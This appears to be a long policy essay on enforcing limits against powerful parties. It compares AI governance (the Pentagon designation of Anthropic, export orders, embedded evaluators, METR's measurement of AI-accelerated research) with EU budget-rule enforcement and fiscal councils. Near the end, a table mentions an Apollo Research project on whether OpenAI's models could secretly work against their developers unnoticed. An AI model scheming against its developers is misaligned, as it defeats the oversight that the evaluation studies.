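The Pentagon argued that a supplier able to influence its models after delivery is a security risk. An army has reason to worry if a contractor with firm views about acceptable uses can alter a system that soldiers depend on. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the argument by two votes to one and upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the ruling. It still stood in mid-November, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

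The government may choose its suppliers, and the appeals ruling means that at least one of the designations had a defensible security purpose. But the California court found that officials had also used a national security power to punish a developer for what it said. An authority that could stop models would give such officials a much stronger way to punish developers.

It is less clear that politics drove the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic. But a different department issued the order after a specific technical complaint and lifted it within three weeks, and OpenAI had to restrict its own model too. Because the government published no reasons, it could not dispel the suspicion of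 a political motive even if it had acted in good faith.

Political direction can also work in a developer's favour. An authority that answers to a president or a trade commissioner may overlook a dangerous model made by a friendly company. This leniency is harder to detect, because when nobody blocks a release, there is no order to challenge in court.

### Limits on the authority itself

The powers used or proposed so far leave officials with very different amounts of freedom:

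| | EU AI Act | June 2026 export order | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | A breach or a serious systemic risk | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Evidence | Information requests and, if needed, an evaluation | None made public | Outside testing and audits |
| Models still inside the company | Disputed | Only access by foreign staff | Covered |
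| Check on officials | EU courts can review the decision | Lawsuits, under a statute that limits ordinary court review | A defined administrative process |

In his June essay, Amodei proposed limiting the blocking power to his four risks and requiring an outside assessment before it could be used. An official who wanted to punish a company for its opinions would then need a tester to find, say, a biological risk. Amodei also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but the essay does not specify them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure into law.

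The Commerce Department could do part of this without Congress. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the department publish guidance on what the threat is, what steps would remove the restriction, and how likely other models are to have the same weakness. Mayer Brown proposes that the department identify the technical features that concern it and list them in an existing category of export controls. Every developer would then face the same written test, and a company that believed officials had singled it out could compare its model with its competitors' models.

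A second enforcer would help prevent favouritism. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum, so that California or New York could still act if the federal government spared a developer. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block much of that state action. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the Act's two sponsors, called in November for a version that leaves stricter state laws in force. That version will have a better chance in the House after Democrats take control in January.

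These protections take time, and the harms cited to justify a blocking power may leave very little time to act. A regulator that must commission an outside assessment, hear the developer and publish its reasons could take months to stop a model that is already attacking other companies' computers. One solution is to let officials suspend a model at once for a short period, after which the suspension lapses unless they have justified it in public to a court or an independent panel. Lutnick imposed the June order "until further notice", with no such deadline.

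## Will parties bound by a rule punish one another? The EU budget rules

All four views need an enforcer willing to act against a powerful party. The industry body in the second view would probably find this hardest, because developers would sit on the board that punishes them. EU governments have worked under a similar arrangement since the 1990s. They set limits on their own borrowing, and their finance ministers vote on whether to punish a government that exceeds them. The European Commission, whose AI Office now supervises developers, brings the cases. By early December 2026 the EU had never fined a government for an excessive deficit, although it had fined governments for misreporting statistics.

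### The limits and the procedure

The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992 to create the common currency, limits a government's yearly deficit to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year). It limits total debt to 60% of GDP, but a government above that line still complies if its debt is falling fast enough. Governments that share a currency have a reason to care about one another's borrowing, since heavy borrowing by one can raise costs for the rest and make the central bank's job harder. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and details.

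The two limits are consistent when an economy grows by about 5% a year, including inflation, as Europe's did when the Pact began. Suppose an economy of €100 billion has a government debt of €60 billion. The economy grows to €105 billion and the government borrows 3% of that, or €3.15 billion. The debt is now €63.15 billion, which is still about 60% of GDP. If the economy grew by only 2%, a 3% deficit would raise the debt to almost 62% of GDP. European growth slowed, and by 2011 a government could stay within the deficit limit and still see its debt rise as a share of GDP.

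The excessive deficit procedure is now in Article 126 of the EU's main treaty and was in Article 104 in 2003. The text quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) sets out who does what:

1. The Commission monitors deficits and debts. If a government appears to be over a limit, the Commission writes a report, and a committee of finance officials gives an opinion on it.
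2. If the Commission considers the deficit excessive, it tells the Council, which for this purpose means the EU's finance ministers. The ministers decide whether they agree.
3. On the Commission's recommendation, the ministers tell the government what to correct and by when.
4. If the government does not respond properly, the ministers can find that it has taken "no effective action".
5. The ministers can then give formal notice, which orders the government to cut its deficit by a deadline. Only ministers from euro countries vote on this.
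6. If a euro government ignores the notice, the ministers can impose sanctions, including a compulsory deposit or a fine.

In 2003, every decision from the third step onwards needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the government concerned. The Commission therefore measured compliance and accused governments of breaking the rules, but the other governments decided whether a breach had occurred and whether to punish it.

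When a government breaks most other EU laws, the Commission can sue it in the Court of Justice. Under the budget rules, the treaty bars these infringement actions at every step before sanctions. Larch, an economist who heads the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, and Dermine, a professor of EU law, wrote in 2023 that the designers of the euro did not want governments taken to court over the Council's budget recommendations. The designers' caution was reasonable, because taxing and spending are central to a national parliament's work, and judges have no special skill in deciding how fast a country in recession should make cuts.

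Instead, governments made a political promise in a resolution of June 1997. They committed the Council to enforce the Pact rigorously and on time, and invited it always to impose sanctions on a euro government that failed to correct its deficit. They also asked ministers to explain in writing any decision not to act, and to publish how each government had voted. Ministers still kept the power to decide whether to impose sanctions. *Avoiding the Inappropriate* (Sacher 2022) recounts that France and others had wanted this, while Germany had wanted automatic sanctions.

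### France and Germany, November 2003

Six years later Germany was among the governments that needed the ministers' leniency. The Commission reported on Germany's deficit in November 2002 and on France's in April 2003, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*. The Council found both deficits excessive. It gave Germany until 21 May 2003 and France until 3 October 2003 to take corrective measures, and told France to end its excessive deficit by 2004.

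In October 2003 the Commission concluded that France had taken no effective action. In November it decided that Germany's measures, which had seemed adequate in May, were not enough. It asked the Council to give both governments formal notice. The terms were fairly mild, because both would have until 2005 to bring their deficits back below 3% of GDP. In 2004 France would have to cut its deficit by 1% of GDP and Germany by 0.8%, after adjusting for the state of the economy.

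The finance ministers voted on 25 November, and none of the recommendations reached the required majority. France and Germany were each barred from voting on their own case but could vote on the other's. That restriction does little good when two large members face similar cases at the same time.

The ministers then adopted "conclusions", a kind of document that the treaty does not mention in this procedure. They welcomed each government's promise to bring its deficit below 3% by 2005, agreed to suspend both procedures, and said they would return to formal notice if the governments broke their promises. The Commission had proposed the same deadline, but as part of a formal notice, which would have put France and Germany one step away from a fine.

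Since the Commission could not sue France or Germany, it sued the Council. Later accounts disagree about who won, because the European Court of Justice split the case in two:

| What the Commission challenged | Outcome | The Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ministers' failure to adopt its recommendations | Inadmissible | Without the required majority there was no decision, so the Court had nothing to annul |
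| The conclusions, where they suspended the procedures and changed the earlier recommendations | Annulled | The ministers had departed from the treaty's procedure and from their own regulation |

The court annulled part of the ministers' decision because it tied the suspension to promises the two governments had made for themselves, whereas the regulation allowed a suspension when a government was complying with what the Council had asked of it. The ministers had also changed the Council's earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission, and only the euro countries had voted, when ministers from the other EU countries should have taken part.

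But the Court accepted that a procedure can stall in practice when ministers fail to reach a majority. It said the Commission could instead bring an action for failure to act, but did not decide whether the treaty could ever oblige ministers to take the next step against a government.

Larch and Dermine call the Commission's lawsuit "ultimately unsuccessful", which leaves out the annulment. Arab News' *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision* reported at the time that Commission President Romano Prodi took the ruling as confirmation of the Pact's role, while France said it did not call French budget policy into question. Each was partly right, because the Commission had protected its exclusive right to propose each step, but a minority of governments could still stop the process by withholding their votes. Daniel Gros of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a research institute in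 Brussels, told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines. In 2005 the governments made the rules more flexible, as a later section discusses.

### Reversing the vote

The debt crisis that began in 2009 led governments to give up some of this protection. A package of laws in 2011 introduced financial sanctions for euro countries at earlier stages of the procedure and made them subject to a reverse majority vote. Under this rule, a sanction that the Commission recommends stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it.

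Suppose that 20 ministers vote on a fine with one vote each, and that a qualified majority is two-thirds, which means 14. (Real votes in the Council also take population into account.)

| For the fine | Against | Abstaining | Ordinary vote: 14 must support it | Reverse vote: 14 must reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 0 | Fine | Fine |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | No fine | Fine |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | No fine | Fine |
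| 2 | 14 | 4 | No fine | No fine |

Under the ordinary rule, a government avoids a fine if seven other governments decline to support the fine. They do not have to defend that government, because abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Under the reverse rule, 14 other governments must vote openly against the fine to block it, and each abstention makes it more likely to pass. In the third row, a fine passes with only three supporters.

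This reform shifted the burden a long way, but it left a gap. Before ministers can fine a government, they must find that it has taken no effective action. The treaty requires an ordinary vote for that finding, and a regulation cannot change the treaty. Euro governments partly closed the gap in a separate treaty of 2012, in which they promised to back the Commission at such steps unless a qualified majority of them objected. The larger weakness was that the Commission had to recommend a sanction before ministers could reject it or let it stand.

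### Four chances to impose a fine

Sacher studied four episodes between 2013 and 2018 in which governments could have faced financial sanctions. He used process tracing, which means spelling out the chain of events that an explanation predicts and then looking for evidence of each link. His evidence came from documents and interviews.

The first case was Belgium, which had until 2012 to bring its deficit below 3% of GDP and missed the deadline. In 2013 the Council found that Belgium had taken no effective action and gave it formal notice. Olli Rehn, the commissioner responsible, declined to propose a fine. He argued that it would be unfair because the new sanctions had become law only in December 2011, when most of the period under review was over.

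France's deadline was originally 2012 as well. The Council moved it to 2013, then to 2015, and in March 2015 to 2017. The Commission recommended that third extension and had not found that France had failed to act, so ministers never had to consider a fine. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, later explained the leeway by saying "because it is France".

The procedure went furthest against Spain and Portugal. In July 2016 the ministers found that neither had taken effective action, which obliged the Commission to recommend a fine. The law allowed the Commission to reduce the amount if a government asked and gave reasons, and both did. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers accepted this in August. The reverse vote worked in the governments' favour, because any minister who wanted a larger fine would have needed a qualified majority to overturn the recommendation.

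Italy's case in 2018 was different because the country was not yet under a procedure. Its new government planned a deficit of 2.4% of GDP for 2019, below the 3% limit but too high for a country whose debt was above 130% of GDP. For the first time, the Commission rejected a euro country's draft budget, and in November it concluded that a procedure over Italy's debt was justified. In December Italy cut the planned deficit to 2.04%, and the Commission dropped the matter.

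Sacher calls the pattern "normative-strategic minimum enforcement". In his account, Commission officials considered sanctions inappropriate in these cases and used the leeway in the rules to avoid applying them fully. He argues that the officials' own sense of what was appropriate explains their behaviour, rather than a rival model he examined in which the Commission acts as an agent carrying out the governments' wishes.

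The officials had some good reasons not to impose fines. A fine takes money from a government that is already short of it. It may also rally voters behind that government and make it less willing to cooperate afterwards. EUobserver's *EU Commission to slash fines on member states breaking fiscal rules* attributes the absence of sanctions partly to fears of turning public opinion against the EU.

This explanation is hard to separate from fear of large governments, however. An official who wanted to avoid a fight with the French government would probably also describe a fine as inappropriate, perhaps sincerely. And because all four episodes ended without a fine, we cannot learn from them what would make the Commission insist on one.

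The Italian case offers some support for an argument Sacher cites, that the threat of a sanction often achieves more than the sanction itself. Italy cut its planned borrowing by about a third of a percent of GDP to avoid a procedure. But a threat keeps working only if governments believe it, and each episode that ended in leniency gave the next government another reason to doubt it.

### How often governments kept to the numbers

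The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, has built a database of compliance from 1998 to 2021. It compares each country's actual results with four rules and ignores the exceptions that the Commission and the ministers can grant. In simplified form, a country complies in a given year if it meets these conditions:

- **Deficit:** the deficit is no more than 3% of GDP, or exceeds that by at most 0.5% of GDP for a single year.
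- **Debt:** debt is below 60% of GDP, or the excess over 60% has been falling by an average of one-twentieth a year over three years.
- **Structural balance:** the budget balance, after removing the effects of booms, recessions and one-off measures, has reached the country's own target or is improving by at least 0.5% of GDP a year.
- **Spending:** public spending, minus the effect of new tax measures, grows no faster than the economy's estimated long-run rate. The limit is lower for countries that have not reached their structural target.

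Averaged over all countries, years and rules, compliance was slightly above 50%, but it varied widely by country. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland were among the countries that complied at least two-thirds of the time. Portugal, Greece, Italy and France complied a third of the time or less. Countries whose debt was above 90% of GDP in the 2010s averaged 33% compliance, compared with 67% for those with debt below 60%. The relationship probably runs in both directions, since breaking the rules adds to debt and a large debt makes the rules harder to meet.

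Governments complied better with the deficit and debt rules, which are the best known, than with the other two. But compliance with those rules rose and fell with the economy. Tax revenue grows in a boom, so a government can stay under the 3% deficit limit while spending more than it can afford later. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80% of EU countries met the deficit and debt rules, but only a few kept spending growth in line with the economy's long-run growth. A similar gap opened in the years before the pandemic. An enforcer that looked mainly at the deficit would have missed the problem when governments could most easily have corrected it.

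After 2011 the Commission treated a country as "broadly compliant" with the structural and spending rules if it missed them by no more than 0.5% of GDP. The average miss among countries that broke these rules then moved towards 0.5%. The database's compilers call this a "magnet" effect and suspect that governments were systematically using the margin.

The database cannot show how governments would have behaved without the Pact, and some of its scores are hypothetical because it applies all four rules to years before some of them existed. Its most encouraging result is that countries did better in years when they were under the procedure, by about 0.5% of GDP on the structural rule and about 1% on the spending rule, after allowing for growth, market turbulence and some other differences. This is a correlation, and governments in trouble may have had to cut anyway. But it is a reason to think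 the procedure may have helped even though it ended without a fine.

### No neutral prosecutor, or rules that nobody could meet

Larch and Dermine argue that the EU can punish a sovereign government, contrary to the common view, but hardly uses the tools it has. The Commission could bring more court cases against the Council for failing to act, and the EU can withhold development funds from a government that breaks the budget rules.

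They blame the lack of a "neutral advocate", someone whose job is to bring the case whatever the political consequences. The Commission's staff assess whether a government has complied, and the commissioners decide what to do. After the reforms that followed the debt crisis, the commissioners' decision settled most cases. But the Commission is also the EU's executive and needs the same governments to support its other policies, so it makes political judgements when it is supposed to enforce the rules neutrally.

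They propose separating the technical assessment from the decision. The Commission could give its own experts more independence or hand part of the assessment to an outside body such as the European Fiscal Board. Larch runs the Board's secretariat, so he has an interest in that proposal. They also want the Court to take a larger role, but they don't go as far as Olivier Blanchard and two other economists, who had earlier proposed letting a special section of the Court decide whether a country's budget policy is acceptable.

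The Commission gave a different explanation when it proposed reforming the rules in 2022 and 2023. It argued that the old rules demanded unrealistic cuts, especially from countries with high debt. Under the debt rule, a country with debt of 130% of GDP, 70 points over the limit, had to cut a twentieth of the excess, or 3.5 points, within a year. If its economy grew by 5%, it could do this while running a deficit of 2.7% of GDP. If its economy grew by 2%, it would need a surplus of almost 1%. Few governments could achieve that without deep cuts, which might slow growth further, so an enforcer that insisted on it might have done real harm.

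This explains much of the leniency towards Italy, but far less of what happened in good years. Compliance with the structural and spending rules got worse in the years before the pandemic, even though economies were growing. The explanation also does not show why a country's size should matter, as Juncker's remark implied.

Neither explanation fits the events of 2003 well. The Commission did act as prosecutor then, and it offered France and Germany more time, but the governments' ministers still blocked the case by refusing to issue a binding order. After the 2011 reform made blocking harder, the Commission did not propose any fine that would cost a government money. An independent assessor would help with this later problem but would have made little difference in 2003.

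### Plans made for each country

The reform that governments adopted in 2024 mostly followed the Commission's explanation. The limits of 3% and 60% remain, but each government now draws up a multi-year plan, which the Commission assesses and the Council approves. The plan sets a yearly ceiling on the growth of net expenditure, which is roughly public spending without interest payments and the effect of new tax measures. The most indebted countries must reduce their debt by an average of at least one percentage point of GDP a year. For a country with debt at 130% of GDP, this is less than a third of the reduction the old rule required in the first year.

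The Commission records each country's overspending in a "control account". It should prepare a report if a country with excessive debt is not close to a balanced budget and overspends by more than 0.3% of GDP in one year, or 0.6% in total (European Commission, 2026). This gives the Commission a clearer trigger, and a government will find it harder to call a ceiling unrealistic after proposing the plan itself. But the Commission still decides whether to accuse a government, so the reform does not create the neutral prosecutor that Larch and Dermine wanted.

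Eight of the ten countries now under the procedure are on hold: Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia (The Brussels Times, *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*). "On hold" has a narrower meaning now than it did for the ministers in 2003. The case stays open and the government must still follow the Council's recommendation, according to the European Commission's *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness*. Italy may leave the procedure in spring 2027 if its final 2026 figures confirm that it has corrected its deficit.

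The other two, Bulgaria and Hungary, face escalation. In June, the European Commission judged in its *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* that Hungary was taking effective action. By November it had changed its assessment, and it expected Hungary's deficit to reach 7.3% of GDP in 2026, up from 4.7% the year before. Hungary does not use the euro, so it cannot be fined, but it risks losing EU funds.

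Germany and Lithuania are also over 3%, as Ekonomist's *AB'de bütçe disiplini alarmı* notes, but the Commission decided in November that opening procedures against them was not justified for now. When it examined Germany a year earlier, it found that defence spending explained the excess, according to Investor.bg's *ЕК предупреждава за риск от неспазване на фискалната политика в България*.

A defence exemption lets a government exceed its spending ceiling by up to 1.5% of GDP to pay for rearmament. Sixteen countries had obtained it by November 2025. A year later, 19 of the EU's 27 members had it, as Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* reports. The security threat is real, and a budget rule that prevented governments from responding to it would probably not survive. But the exemption makes it harder to tell whether the new limits constrain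 anyone, because more than two-thirds of the governments bound by them have permission to exceed them.

### Bulgaria and the first possible fine

Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. Its deficit rose from 3% of GDP in 2024 to 4% in 2025, and the Commission expects 5% in 2026 (Strupczewski, 2026, *EU-Kommission fordert im Defizitstreit Geldstrafe für Bulgarien*). The Council opened an excessive deficit procedure on 10 July. It told Bulgaria to limit net expenditure growth to 4.2% in 2026, present its measures by 15 October and bring the deficit below 3% by 2029 (bne IntelliNews, *EU formally opens excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria*). Spending has instead grown by more than 10%, according to media reports collected by Fakti.bg (*EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit*).

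On 24 November the Commission asked the finance ministers to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis called them "particularly serious cases of non-compliance", as quoted in BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance*. The ministers are due to decide on 11 December.

The Commission has so far recommended only the finding that leads to a fine, according to Fakti.bg's *Tsvetelina Petkova to Rumen Radev*, which is more careful than the many news reports that said the Commission had already recommended a fine. If the ministers agree with the finding, the Commission must then propose the fine, after an amended sanctions regulation takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. The fine could be up to 0.02% of GDP, about €25 million, and the ministers could repeat it every six months. The Commission made fines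 much smaller than before, partly in the hope that they would be easier to use.

The case could still end as Spain's and Portugal's did, but it has moved quickly. If the ministers vote as planned, they will have reached a finding of no effective action five months after opening the procedure. Belgium's case took more than three years to reach that point. In 2003 the Commission asked for the same finding against France four months after the procedure opened, but the ministers did not adopt it.

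Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, called the proposal to fine Bulgaria unfair because other countries under the procedure are also failing to reduce their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Pekанов* reports that Radev's deputy, Atanas Pekanov, complained that the EU was treating Bulgaria, with debt of 30% of GDP, the same as France, with 130%.

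The comparison with France is weaker than it seems, because under the 2024 rules the Commission checks each government against its own spending ceiling. It considers France's draft budget for 2027 compliant, while Bulgaria's spending in 2026 has grown more than twice as fast as the Council allowed. Still, Bulgaria is a small country and the newest member of the euro, so the Commission risks little by acting against it. A fine on France or Italy would be much better evidence that governments are now willing to punish one another.

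## Does a watchdog without power to punish change behaviour?

Because governments rarely punish one another, the EU also relies on watchdogs. National fiscal councils and the European Fiscal Board assess budgets in public but cannot fine anyone. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators, who have similarly limited powers.

A watchdog's published finding can damage the reputation of whoever broke a limit, but it makes a sanction more likely only if an enforcer acts on it.

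### What fiscal councils do

A fiscal council checks whether the forecasts behind a budget are realistic and whether the budget complies with fiscal rules. Some councils write the forecasts themselves, as the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) does in Britain. Since 2013, EU law has required eurozone governments to base their budgets on forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed.

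A 2024 EU directive sets minimum conditions for these councils. Governments must choose members for their expertise, give the council a stable budget and timely information, and let it speak in public. Under a "comply or explain" rule, the government must also either follow each of the council's main assessments or publicly justify not doing so within two months.

Suppose a council concludes on 1 October that a budget assumes too much growth. The finance ministry then has until 1 December to lower its forecast or defend it in writing. Nobody rules on whether the defence is good enough, but opposition parties and lenders can criticise it.

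The European Fiscal Board does a similar job for the EU as a whole. The Commission created it in 2015 to assess how EU institutions apply the budget rules and to advise on budget policy for the euro area. The Commission also appoints its five members and houses its small secretariat, so the Board depends on the institution it most often has to criticise. Even so, the Board concluded that the flexibility the Commission introduced in 2015 had made the rules less transparent and predictable, according to *Five proposals for enforceable EU fiscal rules* (2023), from the Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank.

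National councils can be easier to silence. Hungary set up its first council in 2009. The council criticised a new government's budget plans in 2010, and parliament took away its funding within months. Its replacement has more formal power, including a veto over budgets that break the national debt rule, but its three members are the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and an appointee of the country's president. The veto did not keep Hungary out of the excessive deficit procedure.

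### Honest forecasts and obedient budgets

Fiscal councils matter most where governments' growth forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose a government expects 2% growth and plans a deficit of 2.8% of GDP, just within the EU limit of 3%. If the economy grows by only 1%, tax revenue falls short and benefits cost more. In a typical European country, the deficit then rises by about half a point, to 3.3%. A government that is habitually optimistic can therefore break the rule every year even though its plans comply with it.

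The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was worse in booms and in countries bound by the EU's budget rules. In a later study of the eurozone, Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that governments already over the 3% deficit limit were especially likely to forecast a rapid improvement that did not happen. National budget rules alone did not eliminate the bias, but it was smaller where an independent institution supplied the forecasts.

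Chile was an exception in Frankel's first study because its forecasts had no optimistic bias. Two panels of outside experts estimate the long-run copper price and the economy's underlying growth. The panels cannot punish the finance ministry, but it has to use their estimates, rather than more convenient ones, in the formula that limits its spending.

Economists led by Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun compared EU governments' plans with what happened, and found that countries with a fiscal council made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and complied better with budget rules. An earlier study by Debrun and Tidiane Kinda found that merely having a council made no clear difference to a country's budget balance. The councils associated with better results had legal independence, protected budgets, a role in checking compliance with the rules and a strong presence in the media.

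These correlations may overstate the effect of councils. A government that wants honest budgets is more likely to create a strong council, and it would probably have obeyed the rules anyway. Sweden, one of the best performers in the EU's compliance database, reformed its budget process in the 1990s but did not set up its council until 2007. The EU made councils compulsory, which should provide a better test because reluctant governments had to create them too. But many did so at about the same time, while Europe was recovering from the debt crisis, and a recovery improves budgets and makes forecasts look better. The evidence for an effect is more convincing for forecasts, because a council that writes or endorses the forecast directly changes a number in the budget.

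On 23 September 2022 Britain's finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. He did not publish a forecast from the budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), although it had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, the Bank of England intervened within five days to steady the market, and the government abandoned most of the cuts in October. The missing forecast was only part of the reason for the reaction, because the cuts were large and some pension funds had made risky investments. The OBR had no power to punish the government, but investors who wanted independent figures could do so by selling its bonds.

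### Who should have the last word

Economists and lawyers disagree about how much authority to give such watchdogs. In *Solving the Enforcement Dilemma of the EU Fiscal Rules*, Dermine and Larch (2023) propose giving part of the Commission's technical assessment to the European Fiscal Board or to a group of national councils. The Commission could still decline to act, but it would have to do so despite a published finding written by another body.

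In 2021, Olivier Blanchard, Álvaro Leandro and Jeromin Zettelmeyer proposed a more radical change, replacing the numerical limits with standards. This is like replacing a speed limit with a duty to drive safely. Their standard would require a government to keep its debt sustainable with high probability. To apply it, economists might simulate 1,000 possible futures for a country, each with different growth and interest rates. The budget would probably fail if debt ran out of control in 300 of them, and probably pass if it did so in only 20. Judges in a special section of the European Court of Justice would settle disputes.

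A standard would avoid demanding harsh cuts during a recession. But judges would have to choose between competing economic models, and a government could contest every assumption in them.

The CER opposes giving experts this much control. It argues in *Five proposals for enforceable EU fiscal rules* that only the Commission, backed by national governments, has the legitimacy to press an elected government to change its budget. Watchdogs can evaluate policy but can't enforce the rules. Their quality varies widely, so the CER wants the EU to fund national watchdogs that meet standards for independence and quality. It also wants each step towards a fine to warn bond markets, because past disputes with the Commission have raised governments' borrowing costs.

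The British episode supports the CER's emphasis on people who can act on a warning. Dermine and Larch's proposal fits that view because it would improve the warning and leave the final decision with the Commission.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. The first step of his plan was that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and the main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank.

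Sam Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would follow. The two companies have since made very different arrangements.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

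These terms followed hard bargaining. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators get less favourable terms than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

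OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each for a limited project:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves the staff it may interview |
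| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and rejects the description "independent", because OpenAI has the final say on so much of what the evaluators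 examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

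Some of OpenAI's terms are reasonable. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The projects will probably uncover useful things, but they fall well short of the ordinary employee access Altman promised, because they let outsiders speak only to approved staff, and only for a few months.

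None of this gives evaluators a right of access either. In September, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models and could do nothing about the refusal. European rules are only slightly stronger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the word. They also find that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable.

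METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much time matters. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR had much more time for a separate project at Anthropic, which began before the embedded evaluators arrived. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

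Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR measured progress with an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in 12 months as it would previously have made in 23. On the broader question of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks, METR estimated about double the earlier pace, but would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

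METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Without that help, on a simple reading, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone. Staff polled on Slack said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

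METR also found no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the project. The index may exaggerate practical improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

METR does not charge for its assessments. It lives on donations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. But METR does accept large amounts of free model use from developers, and it needs their permission to investigate them. A developer could put pressure on it without paying it anything.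 (The effects of paying an auditor belong to a later section.)

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For this project, unlike in the embedded arrangement, Anthropic could redact anything. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress, as thezvi describes. METR kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its conclusions relied on the redacted material.

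Readers can therefore examine the trend in the index, but not most of the evidence for what is causing it or how long it might last. They have to trust METR's judgement on these two questions, which matter most for deciding whether to slow down.

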